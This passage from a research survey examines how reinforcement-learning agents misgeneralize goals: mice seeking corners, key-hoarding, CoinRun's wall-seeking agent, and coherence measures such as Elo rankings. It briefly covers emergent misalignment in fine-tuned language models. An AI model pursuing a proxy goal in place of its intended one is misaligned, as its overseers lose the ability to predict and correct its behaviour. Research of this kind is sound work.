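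The paper also tests alternative training methods in which an adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice on those levels. In the corner game, all of these methods prevented misgeneralization at a share of 1%, while standard training did not.

### When the shift changes the available reward

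Langosco and colleagues built the original Keys and Chests, in which an agent walks through a maze, collecting keys and spending one to open each chest. Only opening a chest earns a reward. Training has twice as many chests as keys, and the test has twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use at most half of them. Occasionally the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen distracted it, and it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them.

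Comparing raw returns between training and test can be misleading because the attainable reward changes. With $k$ keys and $c$ chests, an agent can open at most $\min(k,c)$ chests, so the limit is the number of keys in training and the number of chests in the test. Suppose a training maze has 4 keys and 8 chests, and a test maze has 6 keys and 3 chests. An agent that opens 4 chests in the first and 3 in the second loses a quarter of its raw return, even though it opened as many as it could in both. If it opens 3 in each, its raw return stays the same, but its share of the attainable reward rises from 75% to 100%.

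In the version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. An agent can open at most three chests in either, which removes most of this problem. Walls and distances still change the best discounted return, so the researchers wrote a program to calculate it for each level. It checks all 21,600 orders in which an agent could collect three keys and open three chests, with a key in hand for each chest. For each order, it adds up the shortest paths between stops, and it keeps the best total.

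Hoarding keys is hard to detect from the intended return, even when the optimum is known exactly. Langosco and colleagues point out that hoarding brings the agent no benefit and lowers its discounted return, but the loss can be tiny. With $\gamma=0.999$, delaying the last of three chests by 30 steps reduces the return by about 3% of one chest's reward, or 1% of the total. The agent loses much return only if time runs out with chests still closed. It can therefore spend much of its effort on the proxy goal and have almost no regret.

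Abdel Sadek and colleagues found it difficult to define a proxy reward for this game, so they reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. An average above three suggests too much interest in keys, because there are only three chests to open. This measure is weaker than the proxy returns in the cheese games because it has no optimal value to compare with, and because a mouse on its way to a chest in a small maze with ten keys will pick up some by accident. The number of keys carried by an agent with the right goal would be a useful reference.

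### Monsters and trees

In Shah and colleagues' *Monster Gridworld*, the agent's own success causes the distribution shift. The game starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14-by-14 grid. The agent gains 1 point for each apple. It loses 1 point when it collides with a monster, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. Picking up a shield earns no points. A good player should therefore concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

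The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent trained on short episodes has little reason to learn when to stop collecting shields. For each training length, the researchers trained ten agents, dropped the best and the worst, and ran the other eight for 100 episodes each. The 25-step agents collected more shields and fewer apples than the 200-step agents. The 100-step agents behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agents, and once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the rate of a random agent.

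An indifferent agent would pick up shields at that random rate, so the excess is evidence that the 25-step agents were still seeking them. But those agents also kept collecting apples, though fewer. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum between wanting shields only when there are monsters and wanting them always, and place the 25-step agents in the middle. A graded measure can capture that middle position, which a two-outcome classification of runs would lose.

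The experiment doesn't include an agent that pursues only shields, so there is no upper reference for the proxy. This matters because Shah and colleagues require a near-optimal score on some task before they attribute a goal. To meet that requirement for a mixed goal, the experimenter would have to write a reward with separate weights for apples and shields. A good score is weaker evidence of a goal the more freely the experimenter can adjust those weights to fit the behaviour.

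Their *Tree Gridworld* has both references. An agent on a 10-by-10 grid earns 1 for each tree it chops, and there are never more than ten trees. The chance that a new tree appears on a given step depends on the number $n$ still standing:

$$r=\max\left(10^{-6},\;0.3\times\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right)$$

The chance of a new tree appearing is about 29% with nine trees, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. An agent that cuts down the last tree will therefore usually wait a very long time for another. The game never restarts, and the agent learns as it plays.

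To measure how strongly the agent goes for trees, the researchers copied its policy at various points in training and ran each copy in a separate 200-step test with $n$ trees, where every felled tree was replaced at once. They define the *affinity* of policy $\pi$ for trees as

$$a_n(\pi)=\frac{V_n(\pi)-V_n(\text{random})}{V_n(\text{greedy})-V_n(\text{random})}$$

Here $V_n$ is the return in the test with $n$ trees (averaged for the two reference policies), and the greedy policy always goes for trees. This is the normalised score again, with "chop as fast as possible" as the goal. Because trees grow back immediately in the test, overcutting doesn't ruin a policy's score.

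At first the agent rarely chopped trees. As it improved, its reward rose to a peak, and it kept chopping even when only one to three trees were left. Most copies of the game then lost all their trees, and the reward stayed near zero for a long time. The agent eventually learned restraint, and by the end its affinity was near zero with one to six trees and rose sharply from seven. The grid usually held six to nine trees by then.

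The final agent shows why a low proxy score doesn't measure lost skill. With three trees on the grid, it chopped about as much as a random policy, but its high affinity with seven or more trees shows that it could chop. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test is flawed because it places trees at random, whereas in the real game the agent chops the nearest trees first, so the remaining ones tend to be far away.

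### When the scores mislead

In Cheese in the Corner, some levels are unsolvable because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. This happens in about 18% of ordinary levels but only about 7% of distinguishing ones, since a corner is easier to wall off than an interior square. A perfect agent could collect the cheese in about 82% of levels before the shift and about 93% after it, so its average return would rise. An agent whose average return stayed the same would have become worse at collecting cheese it could reach.

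The ceiling for the proxy return is lower still. In the generator Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe, each square of a distinguishing level has a 25% chance of being a wall, apparently including the corner. If an open corner is cut off as often as in ordinary levels, the mouse can reach it in only about $0.75\times0.82$, or roughly 60%, of distinguishing levels. A proxy return of 0.6 would then be nearly perfect. The researchers recommend comparing the cheese return with that of agents trained only on distinguishing levels, but the proxy return needs its own ceiling.

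A low return alone is a poor measure of failure because the level may be unsolvable, and regret doesn't count unsolvable levels as failures. In one test, an adversary chose corner levels for low return instead of high regret. For most training mixes, about 80% of the levels it kept were unsolvable. The agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels.

Overlapping routes cause a different error. Collecting the cheese ends the episode, so a mouse that is heading for the corner and runs over the cheese gets full marks for the cheese and none for the corner. Langosco and colleagues had the same problem with the yellow gem and the red line, and excluded the runs in which the agent had to cross the line to reach the gem. In Cheese on a Dish, the program that calculates the best return for the cheese treats a separate dish as a wall, because touching it ends the game.

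Equal scores for two goals may not reflect equal skill, either. The corner is always in the same place, and only a quarter of the squares are walls, so a policy that moves up or left whenever it can may often get there. Reaching the cheese also requires finding out where it is. Langosco and colleagues expect learned proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal in general, so this problem is probably common. Setting the random policy's score to zero removes credit for luck, but an agent can still get credit for following a simple rule. An experimenter could score an "up or left" rule on the same levels, and if the trained agent hardly beats it, a high proxy return is weak evidence of retained skill.

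The optimal reference can also fail. When nobody can calculate the best return on a level, a common substitute is the highest return the agent has ever achieved there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Keys and Chests, where agents are unlikely to get a high return on a distinguishing level by chance. Their estimates of the best return were therefore unreliable, and one of the regret-based training methods did worse than standard training. An evaluator using the same substitute could miss failures, because regret looks small on a level where the agent has never done well.

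A true optimum can be unfair in the opposite direction if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two mazes look identical from the start, but the cheese is down the left passage in one and the right passage in the other, and the mouse has time to try only one passage. Ignoring discounting, the best return in each maze is 1, but no mouse can average more than 0.5 across both. Half a point of average regret is due to missing information, however skilful the mouse is. A fairer reference is the best policy that uses only the agent's observations, but it is harder to compute than a shortest path.

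## Testing whether behaviour fits one goal across situations

*Coherence* is the degree to which an agent's behaviour in many situations fits one stable goal or ranking of goals. An agent that has kept its skills and now pursues a proxy goal should be coherent, so a goal inferred from some of its runs should predict the others. Suppose an experimenter watches a mouse run to the top right corner of a maze, writes a reward for reaching that corner, and finds that the run scores well. The score is weak evidence that the mouse's goal is to reach the corner, because the experimenter chose the reward to fit that run. To test whether this is the goal, the experimenter has to change the walls or the starting square and predict where the mouse will go.

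Without new situations, finding a goal that fits the behaviour is not evidence of coherence, because one can always write a reward that the observed behaviour maximizes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes this point and credits it to the researcher Rohin Shah. An experimenter therefore has to limit the candidate goals, test them on new runs, or preferably do both.

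### Goal or reflex

We can predict the next move of something travelling through a grid in two simple ways. We can assume that it is heading for a particular square and work out the shortest route, or assume that it reacts to whatever is in front of it according to a fixed table. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the comparison between these assumptions into a probability. They took the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we treat a system as having beliefs and goals when this helps us predict it.

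Each way of predicting is an average over many hypotheses, called a mixture:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R)\,p(\tau\mid R),\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d)\,p(\tau\mid d)$$

Here $\tau$ is the run, $R$ is a possible goal, and $d$ is a possible device (a table of reactions). The weights $\eta$ are the priors, or how plausible each hypothesis is before the run. In the grid used by Orseau and colleagues, the four possible goals are balloons of different colours, each with a prior of 1/4. A device responds only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. Six kinds of cell and four moves give 24 situations, so there are more than $10^{14}$ possible tables.

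Real agents make mistakes, and a single wrong step would rule out any goal that demanded perfect play. The model therefore includes a noise term $\varepsilon$. The agent takes a best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$. Since nobody knows $\varepsilon$ in advance, the calculation averages over every value from 0 to 1. If exactly one of the four moves is best at each step, and the agent makes $T^+$ best moves in $T$ steps, this gives

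$$p(\tau\mid R)=\frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{T^+}^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{T-T^+}$$

A flawless run of ten steps has a probability of 1/11 under the right goal. One mistake lowers that to 1/330, which is still far higher than the one in a million for random moves.

Langosco and colleagues used the same method on a 20-by-20 grid to check their definition of goal misgeneralization. They treated every accessible square as a possible goal, with equal prior probability. The table gives results from both papers as negative log-likelihoods, $-\ln p(\tau)$. A lower number means a better prediction, and each one-unit drop means the trajectory was assigned about 2.7 times the probability.

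| Source | Run | As an agent | As a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Straight to a balloon | 11.31 | 18.16 |
| | 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 72.04 | 83.53 |
| | Running in circles | 37.48 | 18.01 |
| | Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 45.55 | 20.09 |
| | 100 random moves | 144.11 | 141.64 |
| Langosco and colleagues | Goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| | Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 |
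| | Capability failure | 72 | 69 |
| | Goal moved, agent follows it | 10.5 | 30.5 |

If agent and device start out equally likely, Bayes' rule turns a row into a probability:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{1}{1+e^{L_{\mathrm{agt}}-L_{\mathrm{dev}}}}$$

where $L$ is the negative log-likelihood. For goal misgeneralization the difference is $14.1-30=-15.9$, which leaves the device about one chance in eight million. For the capability failure it is 3, and the probability of an agent is about 0.05. (Langosco and colleagues give 0.0674, presumably because they worked with unrounded figures.)

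These two verdicts differ a lot in strength. The capability failure consists mostly of 50 random moves, and giving each of four moves a probability of 1/4 for 50 steps yields $50\ln 4 = 69.3$. The device mixture did no better than that, so its tables didn't really predict the run, and it scored better than the goals only because they did slightly worse than chance. The 100 random moves of Orseau and colleagues are a similar case, since chance would give 138.6. It seems wise to compare both numbers with chance before concluding that a failed agent is following a reflex.

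The detour to the balloon is more encouraging, because it shows that an inefficient agent can still count as goal-directed. The run took nearly twice as many steps as necessary, but the method still favoured a goal because a simple table of reactions would be unlikely to reach the balloon at all.

Langosco and colleagues scripted all the runs in their grid rather than taking them from a trained network. The "misgeneralizing" run is a shortest path from a random start to the old goal square. In the "capability failure" run, the agent moves at random unless it crosses the one route it has supposedly memorized, which it then follows. The experiment therefore shows that the formula sorts textbook cases correctly, but not how it would sort the CoinRun agent or the maze agents, which sometimes get stuck halfway. Applying it to those agents would be difficult because, as Langosco and colleagues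 concede, the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large, complex environments, and a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. A small grid has at most a few hundred squares to aim for, but in CoinRun a goal could involve anything on the screen.

### Holding the goal fixed

There is also a gap in the definition, which compares the two probabilities for each run and then averages. Imagine a mouse that walks straight to a different random square every time. Some goal fits each of its runs very well, so it would pass easily, although no single goal predicts where it will go next. The remedy is to multiply the probabilities of all the runs under each goal before averaging over goals:

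$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n)=\sum_R \eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(\tau_i\mid R)$$

Now a single goal has to explain a mouse's behaviour in every situation. A mouse that always heads for the corner still does well on this test, but the mouse with random destinations does badly.

A later measure drops the devices and compares a goal with pure chance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, model an agent that favours actions leading to higher utility (a numerical rating of outcomes), with a strength $\beta$ that they adjust to fit the behaviour as well as possible. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, the score for a single decision is

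$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\ln \pi_{\beta}(a\mid s)-\ln\frac{1}{|A|}\right]$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the modelled agent, $a$ is the action taken in state $s$, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting model predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores the maximum, 0.69. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, since $\beta$ can be negative and avoiding something perfectly is no accident either.

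This measure also assigns lower scores for easy goals. MacDermott and colleagues widened the target in a small grid from one square to as many as four along each of two edges and scored the optimal policy each time. The score fell as the target grew, because more policies would have reached it anyway. This correction is useful for vague proxies such as "end up somewhere on the right".

The score depends on which situations the agent meets, so a distribution shift can change it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest, as future work, that this dependence might help distinguish true goals, which keep predicting behaviour across shifts, from goals that predict it only under one set of conditions.

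The measure has a problem similar to the one with coherence. Any policy without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. The experimenter has to choose which features of the world the goal may refer to, and a poor choice can cause the measure to miss a real goal.

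### Choices between pairs of objects

Predicting which of two objects an agent will reach first takes much less computation than predicting its whole route, which requires a plan for every candidate goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* tests coherence with the simpler prediction. Its mazes are 8 by 8 squares, and each training goal has one of three colours and one of four shapes. The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations, then trained copies of every agent on each of eight red or black goals. This produced 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108 in the main analysis. More agents, trained with a distracting second object in the maze, brought the total to 298.

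The tests used 24 objects, some in a colour or shape that had never been a training goal. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs, for a total of more than 8 million episodes across all agents. Training had given the agents no reason to choose consistently. For example, an agent that has learned to reach a red cross could do anything when it meets a green ring and a blue diamond.

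The researchers looked for consistency with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Each object gets a score $V$ for each agent, and the probability that the agent picks $A$ over $B$ is

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

This model is demanding because it has to fit 276 probabilities with only 24 scores. If an agent picks a cross over a ring three times out of four, and a ring over a diamond three times out of four, the two 3 to 1 odds multiply to 9 to 1, so under the model it should pick the cross over the diamond 90% of the time. If it preferred the diamond to the cross instead, its preferences would form a cycle, and no set of scores would fit them.

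To test the fit, the researchers split each agent's pairs of objects into four parts, computed scores from three, and used them to predict the choices in the fourth. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs (standard error 0.18 percentage points), compared with 50% for guessing. This average covers almost all the agents, including those trained with distractors, but excludes near-ties, where the two objects' shares of the choices differed by less than 10 percentage points. The predicted shares were off by about 9 points on average.

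So most of these agents seem to have a fairly stable ranking of objects. The held-out pairs were not entirely new, though, because every object appears in 23 pairs and the scores had already drawn on about 17 of them. The test shows that an agent's choices among familiar test objects are consistent. A test with a new kind of object would be harder to pass.

The rankings also showed that goals from earlier training still influenced what agents preferred. One agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and were slower to value the new feature. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues saw with the yellow gem and the red line. The two studies used different objects and networks, so neither result looks like a general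 rule.

The researchers then tried to predict the rankings from the training history alone. Their model, called latent policy gradients, values an object as the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Simulated training on a goal raises the values of its features, and shifts those of related features, until the goal's total value reaches a fixed level. Using the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, the model identifies the preferred object in 87.71% of the clear cases. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of two-stage agents much better than a uniform guess. Because the model derives the goal from an agent's training history, before anyone has watched the agent play, there is less room to invent a goal afterwards.

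However, each of these agents came from a single random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek saw preferences change with the seed. They also tested their colour-channel explanation. If it is right, an agent that prefers a green line to a red one should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line, since yellow contains green. Across 100 agents, the first preference explained 56% of the variation in the second. One outlier chose the green line over the red line and the red line over the yellow gem, a consistent ranking that the colour-channel explanation alone doesn't predict.

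### When the agent reaches neither object

A pairwise test can make an agent look coherent even if it rarely reaches either object. Suppose an agent runs out of time in 96 of 100 episodes, reaches a cross in three, and reaches a ring in one. If we count only the episodes that ended at an object, the agent reached the cross 75% of the time and seems to have a clear preference.

The Elo calculation in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* does account for these failures, by treating "neither object" as another competitor with a score fixed at zero. In the example, the cross would score about −600 and the ring about −790. The gap corresponds to the 3-to-1 preference, and the negative scores show that the agent usually reached neither object. But the 89.73% figure covers only which object beat the other, so it depends on the gap between the scores, not their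 signs.

The paper doesn't tabulate how often agents reached neither object. An appendix reports that agents "typically don't pursue most objects", with scores that are negative on average, and that this tendency weakens after longer and more varied training. Another appendix provides indirect evidence. The latent policy gradient model's accuracy drops from 87.71% to 79.03% when the researchers discard the runs that reached neither object and rescale the rest. Discarding those runs can't change which object came out ahead, but it magnifies small differences, so pairs that an agent mostly ignored can now clear the 10-point threshold. If that explains the drop, such pairs must be fairly common, and the model must be worse at predicting them.

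An agent may reach neither object because it is stuck, because it can't perceive the objects clearly, or because neither resembles anything it learned to pursue. Only the first is a loss of navigating skill. The best evidence for goal misgeneralization is therefore a consistent preference on pairs where the agent nearly always reaches something. Ramanauskas and Şimşek scored preference and skill separately, which helps identify such cases. Of their 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was highly capable. Another agent did worse than random movement when choosing between two lines of a single pure colour.

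### The permeable wall

Two proxy goals that predict the same behaviour can only be distinguished in a situation where their predictions differ, so the experimenter has to build one. Langosco and colleagues did this in CoinRun by making the end wall permeable, which separates "reach the wall" from "keep moving right". The agent reached the wall 114 times and passed through every time, so the true rate of stopping is probably below 3%.

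"Keep moving right" is the better description of what this agent does, because after walking into the wall it kept going right and did not come back. Walking into the wall is weaker evidence, since an agent whose goal was to be at the wall might also press against it out of habit while the wall held it in place. Training offered little practice in walking left, so there is a small chance that the agent was unable to return.

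The same experiment showed that two outputs of the network can fit different goals. The *actor* chooses the agent's moves, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, the critic's estimates guide changes to the actor. In a typical run with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor kept the agent moving. An experimenter who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have chosen "reach the wall" and wrongly predicted that the agent would stay there.

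Interventions can also keep the goal the same and change features that shouldn't matter. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the language model GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square in text grids. They then reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes the length of the shortest route. An agent that always headed for the top right corner would perform differently once the grid was reflected, but the model's performance did not change significantly on any measure. The model therefore probably has no strong bias towards one direction or corner, though the test could have missed a small one.

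Keys affected the model's behaviour even when it didn't need them. In some grids the model needed a key to open a door, and it opened the door every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. Where two routes were equally short and one had a key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without the key. "Reach the goal square" still describes its behaviour well, apart from a slight pull towards keys. Unlike the mice, this model received its goal in the prompt, so the experiment tests how steadily it follows an instruction and gives less evidence about goals it may have acquired in training.

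### Coherent reflexes and mixed goals

Coherence doesn't require much skill. A mouse that pushes against the right-hand wall until time runs out fits the goal "move right" in every maze. The CoinRun agent fits the same goal, but it also gets past pits and monsters. A coherence score should therefore be reported with a separate measure of skill.

A system's behaviour can fit a goal even if the system doesn't plan. A thermostat follows a reflex, "heat when the room is too cold", but "keep the room near the set temperature" describes it about equally well. Orseau and colleagues give a more striking example, the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. Its mechanism amounts to a huge list of numbers, and "it wants to win" is a far shorter description. Their probability reflects which description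 is more useful to an observer, so a high value doesn't show that the network contains a goal or works out how to reach it.

Conversely, a highly competent agent can still fail a test for a single goal. One run in *Agents and Devices* starts towards one balloon and then turns back for another. The run's negative log-likelihood is 92.1 under a model of an agent with one fixed goal, a worse fit than the 64.5 under a device model. If the agent model allows an occasional change of goal, with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, the figure for the same moves falls to 30.3 and the run looks clearly like an agent's.

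The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied is a real case of this kind. Always predicting "cheese" would be right in 71.4% of the mazes that forced a choice. Mini and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to three distances: from the cheese to the top right corner, from the fork in the route to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese on foot. On mazes not used to fit it, the model predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. Straight-line distance mattered even after they allowed for walking distance, as though the agent responded to cheese that looked close even when the route to it was long.

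Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals, and that the maze determines which one it pursues. One could also describe it as having a single goal that weighs nearness to the cheese against nearness to the corner. Both descriptions are more flexible than "reach the cheese", and with enough conditions a description could fit any set of runs. These two are worth taking seriously because they improve predictions on held-out mazes, although about 18% of those predictions are still wrong.

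## Ruling out lost skill, lost perception and chance

An agent that misses the coin and ends up at the wall seems to have swapped one goal for another, but the same behavior has other possible explanations, and each needs its own control. The agent's skills may have collapsed, or it may have reached the wall by luck or by replaying a route from training. It may have been unable to detect the coin, or the new levels may have been harder. The experimenter may also have created the pattern by leaving out runs that didn't fit it.

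| Rival explanation | Control | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| General collapse | Measure the same skills before and after the shift | The agent dodges obstacles and finds routes as well as before |
| Chance | Run a random policy, or hide the object from the agent | The agent's choices differ clearly from the baseline |
| Memorised route | Test on layouts the agent has never met | The agent takes efficient routes through them |
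| Failure to see the object | Add or remove the object and change nothing else | The agent's behaviour or internal activity changes |
| Harder task | Train another agent on the shifted levels | That agent does well on them |
| Selective exclusion | Count every run and every training seed | The pattern survives whatever happened in the missing runs |

### One agent, two failures

The agent that followed a bot through coloured spheres is an unusually good test case because researchers put it through both kinds of failure. DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team built it and described it in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022). The agent moves through simulated 3D worlds with bumpy ground and obstacles. In each episode, the program scatters the spheres at random and picks a secret circular order. The agent earns 1 point for the first sphere it enters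 and for each later one it enters in the correct order. It loses 1 point for a wrong sphere and must then continue as if that sphere were its first. The reverse order also counts as correct, so with five spheres, a random guess at the whole order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

During training, the agent sees an expert bot for part of the episode. The bot knows the order and disappears at unpredictable moments, so training rewards the agent for following the bot and then remembering the route.

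Shah and colleagues tested the trained agent in worlds 32 metres across, with obstacles and five spheres. They illustrate the upside-down view with a single episode, in which the agent gets stuck. For the other shift, they paired the agent with the expert, a bot that behaves randomly, or an "anti-expert" that always goes to a wrong sphere next, using 100 random seeds for each pairing. The agent kept following the anti-expert and scored far below a random policy.

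A random policy is a rather weak comparison here because it seldom enters more than one sphere, so it has little chance to lose points. A stronger comparison would be an agent that walks efficiently between the five spheres but picks each next one at random. After a wrong sphere, two of the other four count as correct, so on average it breaks even on the next visit. After a correct sphere, only one of the other four counts as correct, so it loses half a point on average. About 40% of its visits come after a correct one, so it loses roughly 0.2 points per visit in the long run. An agent that copies the anti-expert loses a full point on every visit after the first. Points lost per visit would therefore distinguish copying from skilful but aimless wandering, which a total score can't always do.

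The team that built the agent had already run a good control for chance, borrowed from research on imitation in animals. Each task has two equally rewarding solutions, the order and its reverse, and the expert demonstrates only one of them. In 1,000 trials, every complete correct circuit the agent made went in the demonstrated direction, where chance would predict about half. (The count leaves out incomplete circuits, so it says nothing about how often the agent succeeded.) The team also compared the agent's score with and without the expert:

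$$\text{CT}=\frac{A_{\text{full}}+A_{\text{half}}-2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

Here $E$ is the expert's score, and the three $A$ terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout, absent throughout, or present for the first half only. Subtracting $A_{\text{solo}}$ removes what the agent could have scored by luck or by its own exploration. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0. One that follows perfectly but forgets everything gets about 0.75, and one that also remembers gets about 1. The agent reached 0.85 on unfamiliar four-sphere tasks without obstacles, with a recorded human as the expert.

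Because these worlds were new, the agent can't have been replaying a route from training, but it can memorise a route within an episode. In one episode the bot demonstrated a wrong route and then disappeared, and the agent kept repeating that route alone, so it was doing more than staying close to the bot. The Cultural General Intelligence Team concede that they can't tell whether the agent remembers a path through space or the order of the spheres. They suggest moving the spheres when the bot disappears. An agent that remembers a path would then walk to where the spheres used to be.

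The agent probably didn't fail because the anti-expert's route was harder to walk. A wrong order may make the path cross itself more often, which tends to make it longer, but in flat, empty worlds the agent could remember five-sphere routes with every possible number of crossings.

The evidence that the agent kept its skill at navigating and copying is therefore strong, but there is less evidence that it could have done the intended task. With a misleading partner, that task means working out the order by trial and error, and the team found that the agent could not solve the task when no bot was present. The agent could observe its past rewards, but this doesn't show that it could use them to find the order. The capabilities Shah and colleagues list for this agent are moving through the environment and imitating another agent. Their own definition requires the capabilities needed for the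 intended goal, so the case is less clear than it looks. The ability can at least be learned, since another agent, trained only in a small flat world with four spheres, first learned to copy the expert and later learned to find the order by experiment.

### When everything breaks

The altered-contrast test from Langosco and colleagues' talk is an example of real collapse. They label it a capability failure in their slides but give no counts, so the example doesn't show how often changing the contrast has this effect.

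When the coin is moved, an agent that can no longer make sense of the image should get worse at everything, including jumping and dodging, but one that merely fails to recognise coins could do everything else as well as before. Intact dodging therefore rules out a general collapse, but the agent may still be failing to recognise the coin.

Researchers who study language models use a similar control. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly much more widely, an effect known as emergent misalignment. One possible explanation is that the training damaged the model's abilities. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports every model's scores on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge. Most scores stayed in a narrow band, so a catastrophic loss of ability is unlikely to explain differences in behaviour.

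*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) flags a result as possibly confounded when a model's capability score falls more than 5 percentage points below that of the model before fine-tuning. Larger drops in capability tended to go with larger changes in behaviour, but explained only a small part of those changes. The paper also compares models that had gone through similar training on different content, since any general damage from the training should affect all of them. This comparison seems more convincing than the threshold, because a general test can miss damage to the one skill that matters. For example, a model could keep its score on science questions and still have lost the ability to follow a long instruction.

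### Did the agent see the coin?

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their CoinRun agent might not recognise a coin placed anywhere other than the end of the level. Their evidence comes mostly from the critic's estimates of future reward. They took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels and compared the critic's average estimates with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin had no significant effect at any stage.

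They also made attribution maps, which show how sensitive the estimate is to each part of the image. For each pixel $x_i$, the map records the gradient

$$a_i=\frac{\partial V(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $V(x)$ is the critic's estimate for image $x$. A large value means that a slight change in that pixel would change the estimate a lot. The end wall stood out in these maps, and occasionally the coin, the enemies and the buzzsaws did too. Langosco and colleagues found the signs hard to interpret, since buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the estimate even though they are hazards, so they considered only the size of each value. They conclude that the wall seems to matter more to the critic than the coin, but that the coin may matter somewhat.

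The comparison with and without a coin deserves more weight than the maps, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a pixel, which can be quite different from the effect of removing a whole object. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite earlier work showing that maps of this kind are not enough to explain an agent's behaviour and that researchers should also run counterfactual experiments. Removing the coin is such an experiment. Its weakness is that an average over many images would hide the effect if the coin raised the estimate in some and lowered it in others.

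Neither result shows that the network could not detect the coin. In training, the coin was always beside the end wall, so the critic could predict the reward from the wall alone even if the network detected the coin. The critic shares its image-processing layers with the actor, which chooses the moves, so any information about the coin that affects the moves is also available to the critic. The invisible-coin baseline suggests that the coin did affect this agent's moves slightly. Most likely, some information about the coin reached the critic but had almost no effect on its predictions.

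An agent that can't recognise a coin away from the wall seems to have a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, like the mouse that can't tell cheese from floor. There is a good case for this, because a larger reward for coins would change nothing until the agent learned to recognise them.

One argument for saying the agent has a different goal is that it may not have lost any ability. If reaching the wall was enough to earn the reward, training never pushed the network to recognise coins, and its inability to recognise them is a by-product of learning to go right. All the skills it did learn still work, and they still take it to the wall. An observer can predict where it will go next without knowing what it can see.

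If the agent learned in training to recognise coins beside the wall but couldn't recognise them in the middle of a level, it lost a skill when the coin moved, whereas an agent that never used the coin had no such skill to lose. The 950 images suggest that the critic never used the coin, because removing it made no significant difference even at the end of the level, where it had always been. "Learned to go right" therefore seems a fair description of what happened in this agent's training. These measurements don't show whether the agent could fetch a coin if it were briefly trained to do so.

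Similar faults in perception could look like a new goal in one game and lost skill in another. In the CoinRun levels, an agent that can't detect the coin can still head for the wall, so it looks purposeful. In the maze with coloured lines and gems, the objects are in random places, so an agent that can't detect them has nowhere in particular to go. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that some agents trained to reach a yellow line became less capable when the test offered a yellow gem and a blue line, which fits their colour-channel explanation.

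Before studying the network, an experimenter should compare the images it receives with and without the object. If the shrunken images are identical, as they must have been when the lines in the original maze vanished, no network could respond to the object. The test then explains the failure, rather than the agent's skill or goal.

### A wall-follower in a fixed maze

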